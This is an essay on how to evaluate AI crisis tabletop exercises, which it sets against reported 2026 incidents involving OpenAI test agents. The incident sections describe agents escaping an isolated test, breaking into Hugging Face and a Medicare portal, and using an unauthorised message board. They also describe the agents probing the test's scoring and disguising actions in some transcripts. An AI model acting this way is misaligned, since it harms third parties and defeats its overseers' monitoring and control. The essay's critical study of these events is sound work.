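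An experienced person's word is also weak evidence that an exercise is realistic. *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts, using unaided judgement, did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. A former minister who says that a session felt like a real crisis may be right about the atmosphere, but that is poor evidence that a real cabinet would make the same decisions. The minister is a better source on whether an office or a legal power exists.

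### Measuring what participants learn

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising think the game can greatly change players' beliefs about AI. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players often arrive somewhat confident about how AI will develop, and come to appreciate how uncertain the future is. The game also draws their attention to cybersecurity and computing power. The paper acknowledges that these are impressions from talking to players during games and immediately afterwards.

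A separate study was meant to measure the effects with surveys and interviews. An earlier version of the paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues attributes it to "Mani et al.", and the journal version of February 2025 still described it as forthcoming. The study will be far better evidence than facilitators' memories, but if its author is Lara Mani, who helped to develop the online game, it will still need a check by someone outside the project.

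Any such study should ask players the same questions before and after the game. It should also put those questions to people who hear the opening presentation but don't play, which the survey in Fairfax County didn't do.

The choice of questions matters as much as when they are asked. A player who becomes more worried about an AI race has changed their mind, but they have learned something only if the new belief is better founded. Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem. The benefits agency could ask its managers to say who is allowed to order the chatbot offline on a Sunday, then ask again three months later, when they have had time to forget.

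It is harder to establish whether an exercise improves an organisation's later performance. Comparing agencies that hold exercises with agencies that don't would be misleading, because well-run agencies may be more likely to hold them. Suppose the benefits agency has 20 regional offices and draws lots to decide which ten hold their exercise in March and which ten in June. In May, somebody phones each office's duty officer without warning and reports a leak. If eight of the offices that have practised reach the right person, and only four of the others do, the exercise has probably helped.

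The agency would still need to be cautious, because luck alone would give the practised offices a lead at least that large about one time in 12. But every office eventually gets its exercise, and the test takes little more than 20 phone calls.

### Designers, funders and players who already agree

Intelligence Rising has produced many impressions of how governments behave, but few of its players seem to have worked in government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the groups that arranged games, which include university courses, student societies, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. Governments aren't a listed category, though three of the groups are labelled only "other". In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players either worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The slow government reactions reported from the game therefore mostly show how students and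 AI specialists play governments, under rules that encourage slow reactions.

RAND recruited more officials, but its exercises also depend on donors who take the subject seriously. Smith and colleagues name Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn among them. All three have supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but they can still shape what the public reads by funding exercises about one danger and not another.

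Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because people often describe the possible harm as very large, even though it is unclear how it might come about. This is a sensible way to choose a subject, but it means that a large number of exercises about loss of control is not evidence that it is likely.

Designers can be persuaded by their own exercises. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that running it has significantly increased their concern about an AI race, especially the danger of war (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, earlier version of their paper). The facilitators had built the race into the game, so watching it could show them what followed from their assumptions but not whether those assumptions were true.

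### Vivid stories and likely ones

Participants may also come to think an event is likely because they have just spent two hours imagining it. Green lists availability, or judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, among the shortcuts that can distort forecasts. Scenario writers add detail to make a crisis believable, but each added detail makes the exact story less probable. Suppose a story about rogue agents needs five things to happen, each with an even chance once the previous one has occurred. The whole story then has about a 3 per cent chance of happening.

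Organisers can check for this effect by asking players how likely they think two crises are, before and after a session that plays out only one of them. If the briefing contained no new evidence, but players raise their estimate for the crisis they played and leave the other unchanged, the story itself has probably persuaded them.

### Questions for judging a report

- Is the claim about learning, a gap, real behaviour or a remedy, and does the evidence fit that claim?
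- Which findings could the organisers have written from the script alone?
- How many groups played, who was in them, and what changed between runs?
- Did anyone check with the responsible office that the missing plan or power is really missing?
- Did the organisers question participants before the session, and again some months later?
- Did any group play without the proposed remedy?
- Who designed, paid for and evaluated the exercise, and what did they believe beforehand?

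## How the findings compare with the real incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems and an Australian government website. Detailed timelines of both incidents make it possible to check the exercises' earlier findings against real events. The comparison below is an inference from the published accounts, not a finding of the exercises' organisers or the incidents' investigators.

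### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Some of their usual safeguards were switched off. OpenAI calls the attack an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

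| Date | What people at the two companies knew or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and take it offline |
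| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and the two firms realise they are probably investigating the same incident |

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on the company's premises. The report covers 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at the last week of that period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents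 hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that they didn't establish when OpenAI learned of the unauthorised behaviour or review its internal investigation. The entries about what OpenAI's staff knew therefore rest mainly on the company's own account. Josh Hawley, the US senator who has opened an inquiry, says OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The decision of 27 June partly supports his claim. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the message board.

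### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past the blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

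OpenAI's email came 83 days after the break-in, whether both dates are given in American or Australian time. The government counted 84 because it used an American date for one event and an Australian date for the other. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the company took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia.

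OpenAI sent the email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42am on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator didn't hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said his colleagues had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

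### Four findings set against the two events

In the table, "matched" means the problem appeared much as exercise participants had described it and delayed the response. "Partly matched" means it took a different form, and "not tested" means it had no real chance to appear during the event.

| Finding from exercises | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| It takes too long to find out who is responsible | Partly matched | Not tested |
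| Decision-makers depend on the developer's information | Partly matched | Matched |
| Nobody has agreed when a problem becomes a crisis | Partly matched | Partly matched |
| Companies and officials have no established channel | Not tested | Matched |

RAND's players spent their first turn unsure whether China, terrorists or an AI agent had attacked Los Angeles. When Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, it already knew that an AI agent system was responsible. But it couldn't say which model the agents used, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The link to OpenAI was discovered nine days after the break-in began.

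The delay seems to have done less damage than RAND's players would have feared. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of the stolen login details without knowing who had them, and OpenAI stopped its tests after an alert on its own systems. Like RAND's "no-regret" options, these steps made sense whoever was responsible. Neither firm had to consider retaliating against a country, the decision for which RAND's players most needed to know who was responsible. That question didn't arise in Australia, because nobody there knew of an attack until the company behind it wrote to them.

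Of the real incidents, the Australian case most clearly matches the exercises' finding of dependence on the developer. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing 12 days after the email. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruder largely with its own AI tools, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's information to understand what OpenAI's agents had done.

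European officials in the FlowGPT exercise wanted government experts who could test models themselves. Those experts would probably have missed both incidents if they had only tested models shortly before release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the Medicare agent was also internal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks independent investigators need more than access to a finished model, including full records of what agents did and interviews with staff.

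OpenAI also lacked a clear threshold for acting. On 27 June its on-call staff had to judge whether strange behaviour during a hacking test was serious enough to stop the test, and they decided it wasn't. In September the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The European officials had been looking for a threshold for a national crisis, and neither incident would have reached one based on harm. A threshold based on behaviour would have worked better. A rule to stop every test in which an agent reached the internet without permission would have given OpenAI reason to act by late May.

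CISA's first AI exercise had helped the agency and companies learn whom to contact after an incident, and the Medicare email shows why that matters. In it, OpenAI described the problem as a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. A tired analyst could easily have mistaken this for a routine tip about a software fault, and the address also received hoaxes.

Yet OpenAI did have contacts in Canberra. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the breach by then. A telephone list alone might not have helped, because OpenAI's staff also needed a rule telling them to use it. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch within a day of OpenAI finding the login details, but contact between two technology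 firms is poor evidence about contact with a government.

### What the scenarios missed

Both incidents began during a developer's own testing. The published scenarios usually begin with criminals, a foreign government, someone tampering with training data, or agents that have already escaped. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise came closest to the real incidents. Its players received uncertain intelligence about a loss of control at an AI laboratory, but they were responding from outside the laboratory. None of the exercises with detailed published findings centres on the person at the developer who sees the first odd alert and must decide whether to interrupt a colleague's test.

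Exercises also normally begin when somebody notices a problem, but nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for up to 54 days. A more realistic exercise would open with a vague email about an event two months earlier. The players would have to work out whether the email described a fault, an attack or a hoax, and whether the agent had been back since.

The scenarios also tend to involve one emergency at a time. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. A national cyber agency could therefore receive dozens of old cases in one week, most of them harmless. Officials do not have to sort through that many cases at once in any exercise described so far.

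The Australian government also faced more mundane difficulties. While officials were still investigating, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. The government also wanted to know whether anyone had broken the law, but HeadTopics reports that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A facilitator running a tabletop exercise could have exposed that gap in a few minutes by asking which official would make the report.

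### What the scenarios supposed

No one is known to have died in either incident. The agents didn't seize driverless cars or factories, and neither case involved a foreign propaganda campaign or criminals with an open-weight model. Unlike the rogue agents in RAND's story, OpenAI's agents were running on systems the company controlled, so it could shut them down, although not all at once. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

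OpenAI's agents also left a great deal of writing behind, while RAND's were silent, so investigators had far more to work with than RAND's players did. Wijk and colleagues concluded from these records that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring system worked. The records weren't fully reliable, since agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated.

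The scenarios aren't forecasts, so these differences don't refute them. The two incidents are also a biased sample, because the public knows about them only because one victim noticed an intruder and a developer reviewed its records and admitted what it found. Criminals using an open-weight model would not have reported themselves. Still, the Hugging Face break-in shouldn't count as evidence for the Los Angeles scenario merely because both involve agents acting without permission.

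### What Australia has changed

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This doesn't yet create a duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government also plans an AI regulator and legislation in 2027. It hasn't released the review's findings, so a state health department can't use them to check its own inbox, much as English care homes couldn't learn from Exercise Cygnus.

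A reporting deadline would address the 29 days or more that OpenAI spent confirming facts, but not the 54 days before the company noticed, which depend on monitoring, or the nine days the warning took to pass through the government. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. Kwon told the hearing that these changes had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster, but it is one case from a period when the company was under intense scrutiny.

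Early notices will also be vaguer, and more of them will turn out to be trivial. Services Australia could test its side of the arrangement by placing one properly marked exercise message among a weekend's hoaxes and timing how long the message takes to reach the cyber coordinator.

### Matches chosen in hindsight

The four findings in the comparison table were chosen after the incidents. Exercises have produced dozens of findings, many of them broad, so some would match almost any incident by chance. Reporting only those matches could make it look as if the exercises had predicted the incidents.

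The marks can also overstate the agreement. Two of the eight entries are full matches, but counting partial matches raises the total to six. There is no mark for a finding that events contradict, and the quick contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face might have earned one. Slow attribution and late warnings are also common in ordinary cyberattacks, so a match may show only that exercises about AI resemble exercises about computer security. The dates are less of a problem for the older work. Smith and colleagues published in 2025 and CISA finished its playbook that January, so neither could have adapted its findings to the 2026 incidents.

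Organisers could provide a fairer test by putting predictions in their after-action reports. For example, the benefits agency might predict that a developer's first warning will take more than two days to reach someone with the power to switch off the chatbot. It would also name in advance the public register or reporting scheme it will use for the next ten incidents, so that nobody can leave out those that don't fit the prediction. The Medicare email would have fitted, but it can't count as evidence for the prediction because it helped to suggest it.
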